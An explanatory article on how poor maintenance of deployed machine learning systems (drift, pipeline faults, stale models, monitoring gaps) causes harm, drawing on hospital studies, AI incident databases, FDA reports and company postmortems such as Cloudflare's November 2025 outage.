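# Harm from poorly maintained machine learning systems after deployment

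## What maintaining a deployed model involves

A machine learning model is a program that developers train on past records so that it can estimate something about new cases, such as whether a payment is fraudulent or how likely a patient is to fall ill. Before launch, they test it on records held back from training. After launch, it depends on things they only partly control, including the databases that feed it, the people it makes predictions about and the staff who read its output. Maintenance is the work of keeping this whole system running as it did when the model passed its tests. A maintenance failure is a fault in this work (altered inputs, a bad setting, faulty code, absent monitoring or too few staff) rather than in how the developers trained the model.

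*Hidden Technical Debt in Machine Learning Systems* (Sculley, Holt et al., 2015), written by engineers at Google, is the best-known early statement of the problem. It observed that teams can build and launch these systems fairly quickly and cheaply but then find them hard and expensive to maintain. It borrowed the term "technical debt", which Ward Cunningham introduced in 1992 for the later work created by moving fast in software engineering. Like a loan, a shortcut can be a sensible choice, but someone has to deal with it later. Machine learning systems have the maintenance problems of ordinary software as well as their own. In a mature system, the learning code may be 5% of the total or less, and most of the rest moves data from place to place. The parts are also hard to fix separately. A model weighs its inputs jointly, so changing one input can alter the effect of all the others, which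 the paper calls "Changing Anything Changes Everything". The paper draws on experience inside one company and doesn't count how often these problems occur, so it is better evidence that they exist than that they are common.

### One prediction, from database to bedside

A single prediction can depend on many connected programs. *Mind the Performance Gap* (Ötles, Oh and colleagues, 2021) describes a model at the University of Michigan's hospital that estimated, every day and for every adult inpatient, the risk of catching *Clostridioides difficile*, a bacterial infection that spreads in hospitals. Nurses and doctors first enter data such as temperatures and antibiotic orders into the record system. Programs copy new medications, vital signs and bed locations from there into a live table within eight hours, while laboratory results and admissions arrive through separate feeds. Other programs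 turn these entries into 8,070 yes-or-no input variables, called features. The model computes a weighted sum of the features and converts it into a number between 0 and 1. This chain of programs is called the pipeline. Patients count as high risk if their final score is above a threshold, which the researchers set at the 95th percentile of the scores from 2018–19. No clinician saw the scores during the study, but in ordinary use a nurse or doctor would respond to a high score by isolating the patient or reconsidering the antibiotic.

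Every one of these links can change after launch. *The Clinician and Dataset Shift in Artificial Intelligence* (Finlayson, Subbaswamy and colleagues, 2021), a letter to a medical journal, lists ways this happens in hospitals, many of which begin with the source data. For example, a laboratory may adopt a more sensitive test for troponin, a protein in the blood. The older tests were positive almost only in patients with a heart attack, but the newer ones can be positive for many reasons, so a positive result in the record is now weaker evidence of a heart attack. The letter's supplement also describes a model for predicting deaths in intensive care that abruptly lost accuracy after a change of data software, because the new product recorded identical measurements slightly differently.

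Correcting an error in a model's input can also make its predictions worse. Sculley and colleagues give the hypothetical example of a model that uses a badly calibrated signal from another team. The model's training has compensated for the error, so its predictions go wrong when the other team corrects the signal without announcing it. Thresholds have a similar weakness, since people often set them by hand and a retrained model may produce scores on a different scale. Even without retraining, the Michigan threshold did less well in the live year, when 2.6% of flagged patients went on to test positive, compared with 3.6% the year before.

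People who use a model also change how they work in response to it. Finlayson and colleagues cite radiologists who became worse at finding disease because they relied too much on software that marks suspicious areas on mammograms. When staff act on a model's score, their actions change the records used to train the next version.

### Drift in the inputs, the relationship and the base rate

Some of these changes are faults, and others happen because the world has changed. Statisticians describe the second kind using X for the features and Y for the outcome. Data drift is a change in P(X), the mix of inputs the model receives. Concept drift is a change in P(Y|X), the probability of the outcome given those inputs. Either can shift the base rate P(Y), the overall frequency of the outcome, because the base rate is the sum of P(Y|X) over all kinds of patient, each weighted by its share in P(X).

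A simplified version of the infection score shows the difference. Suppose it uses one feature, whether the patient takes a certain antibiotic, and assigns a risk of 2% to patients who do and 0.25% to those who do not. The figures below are invented, except for the starting base rate of 0.6%, which matches Michigan's in 2019–20.

| Situation, per 10,000 patients | On the antibiotic | Infections among them | Infections among the rest | Total the model predicts | Total that occurs |
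|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| At launch | 2,000 | 40 | 20 | 60 | 60 |
| Data drift: doctors prescribe the drug twice as often | 4,000 | 80 | 15 | 95 | 95 |
| Concept drift: a new precaution halves the risk for patients on the drug | 2,000 | 20 | 20 | 60 | 40 |
| Base-rate shift: an outbreak doubles infections in both groups | 2,000 | 80 | 40 | 60 | 120 |

Under data drift, the individual estimates remain correct, and the main practical effect is more high-risk patients. (A real model may do worse if its training data included few patients like the newcomers.) Concept drift is harder to catch because the inputs look exactly as they did at launch, and the error appears only when someone compares predictions with outcomes. In the outbreak, the model still ranks patients correctly, but every probability is half what it should be. Rescaling the output would restore the score's calibration, which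 is the agreement between predicted probabilities and how often the outcome occurs.

The outbreak in the table also changes P(Y|X), which is why the last two categories are easy to confuse. In a pure base-rate shift, though, the infected patients are the same sort of people as before; there are just more of them. *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health* (2025) proposes testing for this by comparing the inputs within each outcome group.

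In the real Michigan data, 116 of the 8,070 features differed significantly between 2019–20 and 2020–21, and the infection rate rose from 0.6% to 0.7%. It is harder to say whether the relationship between the features and infection changed, though Ötles and colleagues mention pandemic rules on gowns and gloves as something that could change it. A starker example comes from another score at the same hospital, which alerted staff to sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The hospital switched off the alert in April 2020 after nurses complained of too many alarms. Finlayson and colleagues, one of whom chaired the committee responsible, explain that the arrival of COVID-19 had altered the relationship between fever and bacterial sepsis. *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals* more cautiously states that such a shift could have caused the alarms, but adds that even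 accurate alerts disrupt a ward short of resources, and that in the first wave more than a quarter of hospitalised patients needed a transfer to intensive care or died.

### Faults in the pipeline and in its upkeep

A broken data pipeline can look like drift. *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* (Leest, Gerostathopoulos et al., 2026) gives the example of a music streaming service that predicts which subscribers will cancel. If users listen less, recorded activity falls and more of them really are about to cancel. If a program fails to match some users with their listening records and fills the blanks with zeros, recorded activity falls in the same way, but users are no more likely to cancel. The first situation may call for retraining the model and the second for repairing the program. Confusing them can make matters worse, because retraining on corrupted data fits the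 model to the corruption (Sadeghian, Shafaei et al., *Retrain, Alert, or Rollback?*, 2026). Larger disturbances also aren't always more harmful. According to Leest and colleagues, losing a whole group of columns might hardly matter, while a short delay in one other feature does real damage.

Training-serving skew is a difference between how programs compute the inputs in training and how they compute them in live use. It arises easily, since developers usually train on tidy historical data with flexible code and then need something faster for live traffic. The Michigan researchers managed to measure its effect separately from that of drift. Their training data had come from a research warehouse, which received records between a day and a week late and after more processing. When the live year was over, they extracted the same patients again from this warehouse and ran the same model on both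 versions. They scored each by the chance that the model ranks a patient who will be infected above one who will not:

- 0.778 on the previous year's warehouse data
- 0.783 on the live year's warehouse data
- 0.767 on the data that the live pipeline had delivered

The decline in ranking was small and not statistically significant, and all of it came from the pipeline. A year of change in patients and practice did not worsen ranking, but it caused most of the deterioration in calibration. The medication histories seem to have been the weakest input. In the first half of the live year, replacing them with the warehouse's version raised the ranking figure from 0.769 to 0.787.

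In *The ML Test Score* (2017), Breck, Cai and colleagues listed 28 checks for machine learning systems in live use and reviewed them with 36 teams at Google. They judged that comparing training inputs with live inputs was perhaps the most important check and the least adopted, although differences between the two had caused problems in live use for many of the teams.

A deployed model can also be misconfigured. Settings determine which features a model uses, which dates of data it ignores and how it treats missing values, and in a mature system the lines of settings can outnumber the lines of code. Sculley and colleagues give invented but realistic examples: one feature was logged incorrectly for three days in September, another does not exist before October 7, and a third needs different code for data from before and after November 1. They add that engineers often treat settings as an afterthought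 and may not test them.

A model can also fail because nobody updates it. A stale model is one still in use after the data or conditions it was fitted to have changed. *Evaluation of domain generalization and adaptation on improving model robustness* measures this effect in a model that predicts sepsis, fitted to intensive-care records from 2008–2010. Suppose doctors act when the predicted risk exceeds 10%. Among 100 patients admitted in 2017–2019, 11 of whom have sepsis, the model misses one more case than it would have at its original performance, and raises seven more false alarms among the other 89. This loss is modest and hard to notice when looking at one patient at a time. Breck and colleagues describe how a model can become stale when an engineer retrains it by hand once or twice a year, then leaves the team, and the written instructions no longer work. A model's inputs can also become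 stale, for example when a feature depends on a list of the most popular items and the program that refreshes the list has stopped.

### Noticing a fault and undoing it

A monitoring gap exists when no measurement would reveal a failure, or when a measurement did reveal it and nobody acted. One team interviewed by Breck and colleagues realised during the interview that it could not tell whether its worldwide service was giving poor predictions in a single country. Several others assumed that a larger team, which supplied their data or delivered their output, would notice any problem. Acting on a detected failure matters as much as detecting it. *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026), which collected the views of government and outside experts for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, includes the complaint that organisations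 lack a clear plan for what to do once they detect an anomaly.

Label delay makes some gaps unavoidable for a time. The label, meaning the true outcome, often arrives long after the prediction. A bank learns of a default months after it grants the loan, and a fraudulent payment may be discovered only when the cardholder disputes it. If labels take time τ to arrive, then at time t engineers can measure accuracy only for predictions made up to t − τ. In the meantime they monitor the inputs, which are available immediately, even though changes in inputs correlate only weakly with loss of accuracy. Hospitals sometimes use an earlier outcome as a proxy, such as readmission within 30 days when they are interested in readmission within 90.

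Since testing beforehand cannot catch everything, operators limit the damage from each change. In a gradual rollout, or canary release, a new version handles a small share of the traffic while the old one handles the rest, and the share grows only if the results look sound. Rollback means returning to an earlier version known to work. Breck and colleagues advise staff to practise it under normal conditions, because they will have to do it quickly in an emergency. However, in experiments by Sadeghian and colleagues, removing the trial stage (and with it the possibility of rollback) gave better net results on 11 of 13 data streams when one retraining counted as no worse than one wrong prediction. The experiments gave every error the same weight, which is more appropriate for film recommendations than for sepsis alerts, where an error can do serious harm.

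Maintaining a deployed language model also involves maintaining the system prompt (the standing instructions that precede a user's message) and the routing that sends each request to a particular server or model. Often, an outside company hosts the model and sees only part of the information needed to monitor it. InfoQ (2025) reports that one routing error at Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, affected 16% of requests to one model in the worst hour.

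### Telling a maintenance failure from flawed training

A badly trained model and a badly maintained one can produce the same wrong answer. In most cases, the harm is a maintenance failure if it would not have occurred with the system still running as it did in validation, on the kind of inputs that validation covered, and with someone reading its monitors. Otherwise, the fault lies in the training or the design.

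Suppose a city hospital trains and validates a model on its own patients, most of them white, and the model makes more errors for patients who are not white. These errors exist from the first day and perfect maintenance would not remove them, so the fault lies in the training. Now suppose the hospital acquires rural clinics, an example from Finlayson and colleagues, and the model is used on patients unlike any in the validation data. If nobody checks how it performs on them, the resulting errors are a maintenance failure. Drift can also occur without a maintenance failure. The pandemic took the Michigan sepsis alert well outside the conditions it was built for, but nurses reported the problem and the hospital paused the alerts within four weeks of its first COVID-19 admission, as good maintenance requires.

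The question is less useful when nobody validated the live system. A Google course page describes a cancer model that performs superbly in tests because one of its features is the hospital's name, and some hospitals specialise in cancer. New patients have not yet been assigned to a hospital, so the feature is empty and the predictions are terrible. This looks like a design error because nothing has changed since launch, but it is also a difference between training and live inputs that a week of monitoring live results would have exposed.

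Other cases are mixed because poor maintenance let an earlier fault persist. Google Flu Trends, which estimated influenza in the United States, relied too heavily on seasonal patterns from the start, so it missed the 2009 swine flu pandemic, which came out of season. Maintaining the original design would not have prevented that miss. But the product also grew steadily less accurate until it markedly overestimated the disease, and regular comparison with actual case counts could have revealed the decline. Similarly, an installation error in a risk tool at the Dutch probation service went unchecked for years, and regular checks could have prevented most of the wrong scores that followed the first.

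## What incident databases say about causes

One way to learn how often poor maintenance causes harm would be to count cases in a register of AI failures. The best-known register is the AI Incident Database, run by the non-profit Responsible AI Collaborative. By March 2026 it held 1,366 incidents and 5,499 reports about them, according to *Cyber Threat Intelligence for Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026).

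The founders of the AI Incident Database modeled it on aviation, where specialists investigate crashes and publish the causes so that the whole industry can learn from them. The database, however, has no investigators and relies on what is already public. Anyone can submit a news article or other public document through a web form, and editors decide whether it describes a new incident. They accept any event in which someone alleges that an AI system harmed, or nearly harmed, people, property or the environment. Richards, Benn and Zilka found in *From Incidents to Insights* (2025) that most submitters have sent one report, while a handful of people with ties to the database have sent hundreds.

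Incident databases document public failures well but are much weaker on their causes. A reporter who learns that a chatbot insulted a customer seldom learns whether the fault lay in the model, the system prompt or a recent update.

### Inferring a technical cause from a news story

Pittaras and McGregor made the most direct attempt to fill this gap with the Goals, Methods and Failures taxonomy (GMF), presented at a workshop in February 2023 in *A Taxonomic System for Failure Cause Analysis of Open Source AI Incidents*. An annotator reads the articles about an incident and first labels the system's goal, such as translation or face recognition, which is usually obvious. The annotator then infers the system's method from general technical knowledge and the methods used in earlier incidents with the same goal. Next, the annotator searches for incidents involving the same method to help infer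 the technical cause. Each label comes with a supporting passage from the articles, a written explanation and a confidence rating, which is "known" if the annotator is nearly certain and "potential" if the label is only probable.

The paper's worked example is a Palestinian man who posted "good morning" in Arabic on Facebook. The site's software translated it into Hebrew as "attack them", and Israeli police arrested him. The paper labels the causes as distributional bias and limited training data, which both place the fault in training. However, one of the passages it highlights mentions that Facebook had announced a switch to a new kind of translation model that August. If the old model had translated the phrase correctly, the error would have come from an update that wasn't tested well enough. If both models got it wrong, the training data would be the better explanation. An annotator working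 from a newspaper article can't tell which happened, though Facebook could have checked in minutes.

Annotators who look up similar incidents also tend to reuse the labels those incidents already have. They may create new labels, but if earlier translation errors are all labeled "distributional bias", the search will suggest that explanation for the next one. A cause that the press rarely mentions therefore has little chance of becoming common in the database.

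The first batch covered 41 incidents, about 12% of the database at the time. Annotators with doctoral-level expertise gave each incident 3.8 technical causes on average, and across the whole taxonomy they marked just over half of their labels as only potential. By the time of Paeth, Atherton and colleagues' *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database*, a 2025 conference paper by people who edit and annotate the collection, 188 of more than 750 incidents had GMF labels. Three quarters had no technical cause at all. The AI Incident Database's *GMF* page gives counts for the five most common causes at each level of confidence:

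| Cause almost certainly contributed | Incidents | Cause probably contributed | Incidents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generalisation failure | 68 | Limited dataset | 26 |
| Unsafe exposure or access | 47 | Distributional bias | 25 |
| Lack of transparency | 42 | Generalisation failure | 24 |
| Distributional bias | 39 | Incomplete data attribute capture | 20 |
| Misinformation generation hazard | 36 | Underfitting | 15 |

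Concept drift is one of the available labels, but it is not among the five most common for either near-certain or probable causes. Annotators therefore named it as a near-certain cause in at most 36 incidents and as a probable one in at most 15, possibly far fewer. The same limits apply to any label for a wrong setting or a missing monitor. These limits don't show how many incidents involved poor maintenance, because the most common label, failure to generalise, covers both models that never handled a certain kind of input and models that worked until their inputs changed.

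The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research group at Georgetown University, wrote an earlier classification for the AI Incident Database that included causes. The database's French-language page *Qu'est-ce que la taxonomie GMF ?* lists its fields. One cause was "robustness", for systems that became unsafe because of their environment or inputs, which is close to drift. Another was "assurance", for systems that staff could not adequately monitor or control in operation, which is close to a monitoring gap. The page gives counts for severity, sector and type of harm, but none for causes. CSET's second edition concentrates on harm. Two people independently classify each incident, and the database's *CSETv1 Charts* show the sector, how autonomously the system ran and whether it treated groups differently, but not the cause of the failure.

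Turri and Dzombak (2022), in *Why We Need to Know More*, compared three public databases and found that all three had plenty of information on sectors and locations but little on causes. They argued that a useful record needs to cover a longer timeline than an aviation report, including every change to the dataset and every retraining. This information would distinguish a maintenance failure from a flaw present at launch, but journalists almost never have it.

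### Where maintenance would fall among CSET's mechanisms

In a later CSET paper with a broader approach, *The Mechanisms of AI Harm*, Hoffmann (2025) drew on a close study of more than 200 incidents to identify six ways AI leads to harm, then checked them on a random sample of 200 from the database. The intentional ones are harmful design, misuse and attacks on AI systems. The unintentional ones are AI failures, failures of human oversight and "integration harm", in which a system works as intended but does damage because of where it is deployed. One incident can involve several mechanisms.

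AI failures were the largest group by far, with 89 of the 200 incidents. Maintenance has no category of its own, but Hoffmann's definition of AI failure includes systems whose performance degrades, along with errors, malfunctions and biased output. The published total doesn't show how many of the 89 incidents involved systems that had degraded rather than systems that were flawed from the start.

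Some maintenance failures would appear under other headings. Hoffmann's main example of failed human oversight is a voice-recognition program that the testing company ETS used to catch people who sat English tests on behalf of visa applicants to the United Kingdom. Over three years it flagged 97% of the recordings as suspicious. Human reviewers then declared more than half of the tests invalid, and the British government cancelled thousands of visas. Hoffmann's explanation is that people tend to trust a machine's output and rarely depart far from it. That seems right about the individual reviewers, but anyone who had counted the flags would have seen that something was wrong with the program, so this was a monitoring gap too.

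In a similar case, an Arkansas algorithm that decided how many hours of home care disabled people received mishandled conditions such as diabetes and cerebral palsy, which led to wrong results for more than 19% of beneficiaries. People complained, but neither the state agency nor the vendor found the error until a lawsuit forced them to inspect the software. Hoffmann counts this as an AI failure. If the error was there from the start, this is another mixed case, like Google Flu Trends.

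Hoffmann recommends performance standards and testing to reduce AI failures. These should help with models that are already faulty at launch, but a test before launch cannot detect a change in a data feed the following year. How much to spend on protecting against each problem depends on how many of the 89 incidents it caused, which the sample does not show.

### Why the missing causes are hard to recover

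Much of the evidence is missing, so more detailed categories would not be enough. Paeth and colleagues describe problems their editors struggle with, several of which are worst for maintenance failures.

The obvious way to look for a maintenance failure is to check whether the harm began soon after an update or a change in the data, but this requires knowing when the harm began. In the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, the authorities wrongly accused families of fraud, partly because of a discriminatory algorithm, but it is unclear when the harmful parts of the algorithm came into use. During a long incident, the operator may also replace the model or add fixes, so the cause may change from one year to the next.

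The database lists many crashes involving the same makes of car, but the reports often lack the technical details needed to distinguish one crash from another. Without those details, an outsider cannot tell whether an old fault has come back, an update has introduced a new one, or the car never handled that situation properly.

Paeth and colleagues add that no one, including the developer, can establish some facts, because the operator never logged the system's inputs and outputs or the logs have since disappeared. Even compulsory reporting would therefore leave gaps. The missing logs also bias the record, because an organisation that neglected its monitoring is the least able to show afterwards that poor monitoring was to blame.

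When developers know the cause, they rarely publish it. Since 2023 the database's editors have marked reports that contain an official response, hoping for the disclosure customary in cybersecurity, where companies explain what happened and how they fixed it. Richards and colleagues examined all 962 incidents in the database as of March 2025. Editors had marked 163 reports as responses, spread over 48 incidents, but 97% of these reports did not meet the database's definition of a response. Many recorded the reactions of victims or legislators. Others contained a remark that a journalist or regulator had obtained from the company, often blaming somebody else. For instance, after a sepsis model made more errors in a hospital than its developer had advertised, a spokesperson said that customers could tailor the model to their own practice, which may hint at a problem with settings but does not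 identify the cause.

Only five reports were official statements that a developer or deployer had volunteered. They included Microsoft's blog post about Tay, a chatbot that began posting racist messages within a day of its launch, and a security company's field report on a robot that had collided with a toddler in a shopping centre. According to Richards and colleagues, the companies promised to learn and improve but did not say what they were learning or would do differently. As a result, the database captures very little of what developers know, although some companies publish detailed postmortems elsewhere.

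### The OECD monitor and the MIT tracker

The other large collections have similar limits. The OECD's AI Incidents Monitor gathers news stories from around the world in near real time. It therefore includes events that nobody has submitted to a database, but only if a journalist has written about them. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) observes that analysts could identify causes more precisely if they had more information than the press provides. It gives the example of finding out whether bad instructions to the people who rate a model's answers had biased its training.

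In *When AI Fails, What Works?*, Popchanovska, Gjorgjevikj and colleagues (2026) combined 9,705 articles from the OECD monitor, MIT and the AIAAIC collection. They then used a language model to extract what people did about each problem, and found explicit measures in 6,893 of the articles. Their categories include monitoring and staged deployment, which are both maintenance practices, and they also had to add a category for avoidance and denial. These responses are only indirect evidence about causes, because a company that adds monitoring after a scandal may have had none before, or may have had plenty and want to look responsive.

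The MIT tracker takes its incidents from the AI Incident Database and uses a language model to classify them by intent, timing, type of risk and other properties. According to MIT's *Incident overview*, about half of the incidents were intentional and only 2% arose before deployment. Under the AI Incident Database's definition, a risk is post-deployment if it arises once end users have the product. That includes most harm from badly trained models as well as badly maintained ones, so the timing figure doesn't show how many incidents poor maintenance caused.

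A better classifier wouldn't help much either. MIT's *Incident view* reports that the tool agrees with a consensus of human experts about as well as two experts agree with each other. It therefore seems to classify the articles well, but it can't recover a cause that they omit. Low counts in all three databases would hardly be independent confirmation, because the tracker reuses the AI Incident Database's reports and the OECD monitor draws on the same kind of press coverage. Comparing their totals is also risky, since *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (2026) found that organisations differ in how they define, categorise and report incidents.

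### Reports that device makers have to file

US law requires medical device manufacturers to report incidents themselves, rather than leaving this to the press. They must tell the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) when one of their devices may have contributed to a death or serious injury, or has malfunctioned in a way that could contribute to one if it happened again. They can also inspect the device and its logs before reporting.

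*More than Algorithms* (Lyell, Wang and colleagues, 2023) analysed 266 such reports about devices that use machine learning, filed between 2015 and October 2021. Harm occurred in 16% of the events, and another 66% were hazards that could have led to harm. The study attributed 93% of events to the device and 7% to how someone had used it, although problems of use were about four times as likely to hurt someone. The most common contributor, in 82% of events, was the data going into the device rather than the algorithm that processed it.

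This differs greatly from the GMF table, in which limited data, bias and poor generalisation are prominent. Some of the difference must come from the kinds of system involved, such as medical scanners versus chatbots, but some probably comes from who identifies the cause. A manufacturer can see that the algorithm received a damaged or incomplete image, while a reporter sees only the wrong answer.

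The category behind the 82% can include both maintenance failures, such as a connection that starts to drop data after a software update, and input problems that no upkeep would prevent, such as an image blurred because the patient moved. The 82% therefore shouldn't be read as the share of maintenance failures. The reports also don't include how often people used the devices, so they can't provide a rate of problems per use.

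Compulsory reporting is also incomplete, because it works for distinct events, such as a device that freezes or a reading that is plainly wrong, but not for gradual deterioration. Babic, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *A General Framework for Governing Marketed AI/ML Medical Devices*, assessed the FDA's reports on devices authorised from 2010 to 2023. They judged the reporting system inadequate for AI/ML devices, partly because it is poorly suited to capturing concept drift or a change in the mix of patients. A hospital whose model has slowly lost accuracy may have no particular malfunction to report.

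Recalls, in which a manufacturer corrects or withdraws a product, show a similar pattern. Lee, Patel and colleagues (2025), in *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, found 182 recalls affecting 60 of the 950 AI devices that the FDA had authorised by November 2024. The most common reason was an error in diagnosis or measurement, and about 43% of the recalls came within a year of authorisation. Such early recalls suggest faults that were present at launch or introduced by the first updates, rather than models that had become outdated. But an outdated model can be recalled only after someone notices the problem, and either a design flaw or a bad update could cause a measurement error.

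### How far to trust a low count

A press-based database records a maintenance failure as one only if someone notices the harm, a journalist writes about it, a reader submits the article, and an annotator can identify the cause. Suppose, with invented figures, that 1,000 deepfake scams and 1,000 harmful maintenance failures happen in one year. People notice 900 of the scams, because the money is gone, but only 100 of the maintenance failures. If one in twenty noticed cases reaches the database, it gains 45 scams and 5 maintenance failures. The cause of a scam is clear from the article, but the cause of a maintenance failure is clear in perhaps one case in five. The database would then show 45 scams and one identified maintenance failure, even though both were equally common.

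Nobody has measured the real filters, which could be weaker or stronger than this. Hoffmann warns that the database over-represents surprising or controversial events, as do Richards and colleagues, who also note that almost all of its articles are in English. The mix of incidents also depends on which topics are attracting attention. *A Closer Look at the Existing Risks of Generative AI* (2025) analysed 499 publicly reported incidents and traced most of them to how people used the systems. As cases like these accumulate, maintenance failures make up a smaller share of the total even if their number stays the same.

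A low count is more informative where incidents are investigated whether or not the press knows about them. A study of the first pedestrian death caused by an autonomous vehicle, mentioned by Richards and colleagues, identified 24 sources of risk, organisational and cultural as well as technical. The study was possible because the authorities had investigated the crash and published their findings. If a long series of such investigations found no stale models or broken data feeds, that would be real evidence that these rarely cause fatal crashes, but finding none among incidents known only from news stories is weak evidence at best.

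Slow harms are the hardest to count. A loss like the stale sepsis model's is hard to notice in any single patient, so it will seldom reach a reporter. Hoffmann excludes harms that don't occur as separate events. Paeth and colleagues' database accepts harms spread over thousands of people, but they say these are perhaps the most difficult to analyse.

In *Evaluation Blindness*, Bajaj (2026) collected 36 real incidents from court documents, regulatory filings, postmortems and other public sources, and classed 53% as silent, meaning that they came to light only through an audit, a complaint or a manual review, typically weeks or months later. The figure is shaky because the collection is small, one person assembled it, and it includes the British Post Office's Horizon accounting system, which was faulty software but not machine learning. The collection also leaves out undiscovered failures,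 which lowers the percentage, while the press's interest in long-running scandals may raise it. But if even roughly half of the failures that became public set off no alarm, many others could still be undiscovered.

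## Company postmortems of prediction, ranking and driving systems

Unlike journalists, the engineers who run a system can read its logs, look up what changed before a failure and see whether undoing the change restores service. Many companies ask them to write up what they find in a postmortem, an account of the failure, its causes and the fixes. Most postmortems never leave the company, so outsiders see only statistics drawn from large numbers of them and the few cases that companies publish or fail to keep private.

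### Three counts from inside Google and Microsoft

In *How ML Breaks*, Papasian and Underwood (2020) examined outages in one of Google's largest and oldest machine learning pipelines, drawing on almost 15 years of running such pipelines. For each outage, they asked whether machine learning had caused it and whether it arose because the pipeline was distributed across many computers that have to coordinate. Most of the outages had less to do with machine learning than with coordination between computers.

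Huyen (2022), in *Data distribution shifts and monitoring*, reports that 60 of the 96 outages had causes not directly related to machine learning. For example, sometimes the program that schedules jobs made a mistake, or another program joined records from different sources incorrectly. McGlohon (2021), also of Google, reports in *Demystifying ML in Production* that Papasian and Underwood found 30% of the causes inherent to machine learning and 40% inherent to distributed systems. The 30% is lower than the remaining 36 of 96 outages (37.5%) in Huyen's count, so some outages presumably involved machine learning but had causes that also occur in other systems.

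These figures are old and describe one pipeline at one company. The model may still have been affected in the other 60 cases, since a scheduler that skips a job can leave a model stale, and a bad join corrupts its features. Underwood (2021) observed in *SRE for ML* that once a model is stable, poor predictions often come from stalled pipelines, too few resources or wrong settings rather than from the modelling. Nobody had settled whether the model's developers or the reliability engineers should handle these problems.

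A count of outages also overrepresents failures that stop something from running. In another talk, Underwood (2021) warned that the quality of a model's output is hard to monitor, so many incidents first come to light in public.

Huyen expected the share of failures specific to machine learning to grow as the tools for running pipelines matured. Two studies of the Microsoft cloud services that run language models and similar systems for customers show little sign of this, though neither had a category that would show it clearly. *An Empirical Study of Production Incidents in Generative AI Cloud Services* (Chen, Yan and colleagues, 2025) examined engineers' records of severe incidents between June 2020 and February 2024 and classified each by root cause.

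| Root cause | Share of severe incidents | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Infrastructure | 27.2% | Faulty graphics processors produce gibberish |
| Configuration | 24.5% | Engineers set up far too few copies of a model during maintenance |
| Code bug | 21.5% | A program ignores an error, so an invalid model stays in service |
| Customer's own usage | 14.1% | A customer's badly formed queries overload the service |
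| Operating error | 12.7% | Staff use expired credentials or outdated software components |

Most of the examples are maintenance failures, but there is no heading for stale models. Wrong output was the main symptom in 14.5% of the incidents. These included 3.8% in which content filters malfunctioned, either letting harmful content through or blocking legitimate requests.

In their wider set of incidents, including minor ones, Chen and colleagues found that people rather than automatic monitors reported 38.3% of the generative AI incidents, compared with 13.7% for other cloud services. This was partly because 45.9% of the generative AI services were still in development or preview. Engineers had also adapted many of the monitors from other kinds of service, and users were often the first to notice invalid output. The monitors raised more false alarms than those for other cloud services (11.0%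 against 3.8%).

*Enhancing reliability in AI inference services* (Ranganathan, Zhang and Wu, 2025) analysed 156 severe incidents at Microsoft from April to June 2025. Monitors caught about 74% of them, compared with 61.7% in Chen and colleagues' data. The higher rate may not mean that monitoring improved, because the two studies covered different services and levels of severity, and about the same share of the 156 incidents produced a generic server error, which is easy for a monitor to count.

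The breakdown of causes is also less reliable than it looks. Ranganathan and colleagues attributed about 60% of incidents to the software that runs the model and 20% to the infrastructure. When several factors contributed to an incident, they classified it by the one that came first in its summary. A summary is likely to open with a symptom rather than a cause, such as a request that timed out, and timeouts made up about 40% of the largest category.

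### The Cloudflare outage of 18 November 2025

A published postmortem can show how a small change elsewhere in a system disables a model. On 18 November 2025, much of Cloudflare's network, which carries traffic for about 20% of the world's websites, failed for several hours. SiliconANGLE's *Cloudflare outage briefly takes ChatGPT, Claude and other services offline* (2025) also lists Shopify and New Jersey's public transport website among the services reportedly affected.

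Prince (2025), in *Cloudflare outage on November 18, 2025*, traced the failure to an input file for a machine learning model. Prince is Cloudflare's chief executive and published the account the same day. The model gives every request a bot score, which estimates whether a person or a program sent it, and customers use the scores to decide whom to let in. A separate feature file lists the features that the model should use. Because the people who write bots keep changing their methods, a program rebuilds this file every five minutes and sends it to every machine on the network. It went wrong as follows:

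1. At 11:05 UTC, engineers changed the permissions on a database, so that users could see descriptions of some underlying tables that they already had access to.
2. The program that builds the feature file asked the database for all the columns of a table with a certain name, without specifying where the table was. Previously it could see only one such table. Now it also received the columns of the underlying copies, so the same features appeared more than once.
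3. The model used about 60 features, and the proxies (the programs that pass requests between visitors and websites) reserved memory for at most 200. The new file had more than 200.
4. The code that checked this limit had no provision for a file that broke it, so the proxy crashed and visitors saw an error page.

Prince writes that the rows more than doubled and that the file passed 200 features, but doesn't explain how 60 features became so many, since doubling them gives only 120. The mechanism is still clear, and the failure was purely one of maintenance. Nobody had changed the model, and a check on the file before its release (discussed in a later section) could have stopped it.

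The fault came and went because the engineers were introducing the new permissions to one part of the database at a time. The query that built the file ran on a different part each time, and the file was bad only if that part already had the new permissions. If a quarter of the database had them, roughly one file in four would be bad, and the network would fail and then recover with the next good file. Once every part had them, every file was bad and the errors became constant. ThousandEyes' *Cloudflare Outage Analysis* (2025), based on the monitoring company's own measurements from outside Cloudflare, describes how the same test of a service might succeed at 11:35, fail at 11:40 and succeed again at 11:45.

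The database change went out gradually, which is supposed to limit damage, but the file it corrupted went to the whole network at once. The gradual rollout therefore only made the fault harder to recognise.

The failure looked like an attack partly because internal errors don't usually clear up every few minutes. Cloudflare had recently faced a series of very large attacks, and its status page, which runs entirely on other companies' equipment, happened to go down at the same time. Some engineers suspected that an attacker was targeting both. An automated test had detected the problem at 11:31, three minutes after visitors to customers' sites began to see errors. But the team first concentrated on a storage service that the failing proxies had disrupted, and they weren't confident that the feature file was the cause until 13:37. They stopped distributing new files at 14:24 and had an earlier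 version running worldwide by 14:30.

Cloudflare was also moving its customers to a new version of the proxy at the time, and only the new version returned error pages. The old version kept passing requests along, but it couldn't generate bot scores properly and gave every request a zero. Customers' rules treated a zero as a sign of a bot, so those who blocked bots turned away large numbers of real people. Customers who didn't use the scores noticed nothing. For anyone who depends on a model, this failure is more worrying than a crash, because a score of zero looks like an ordinary prediction and doesn't set off alarms.

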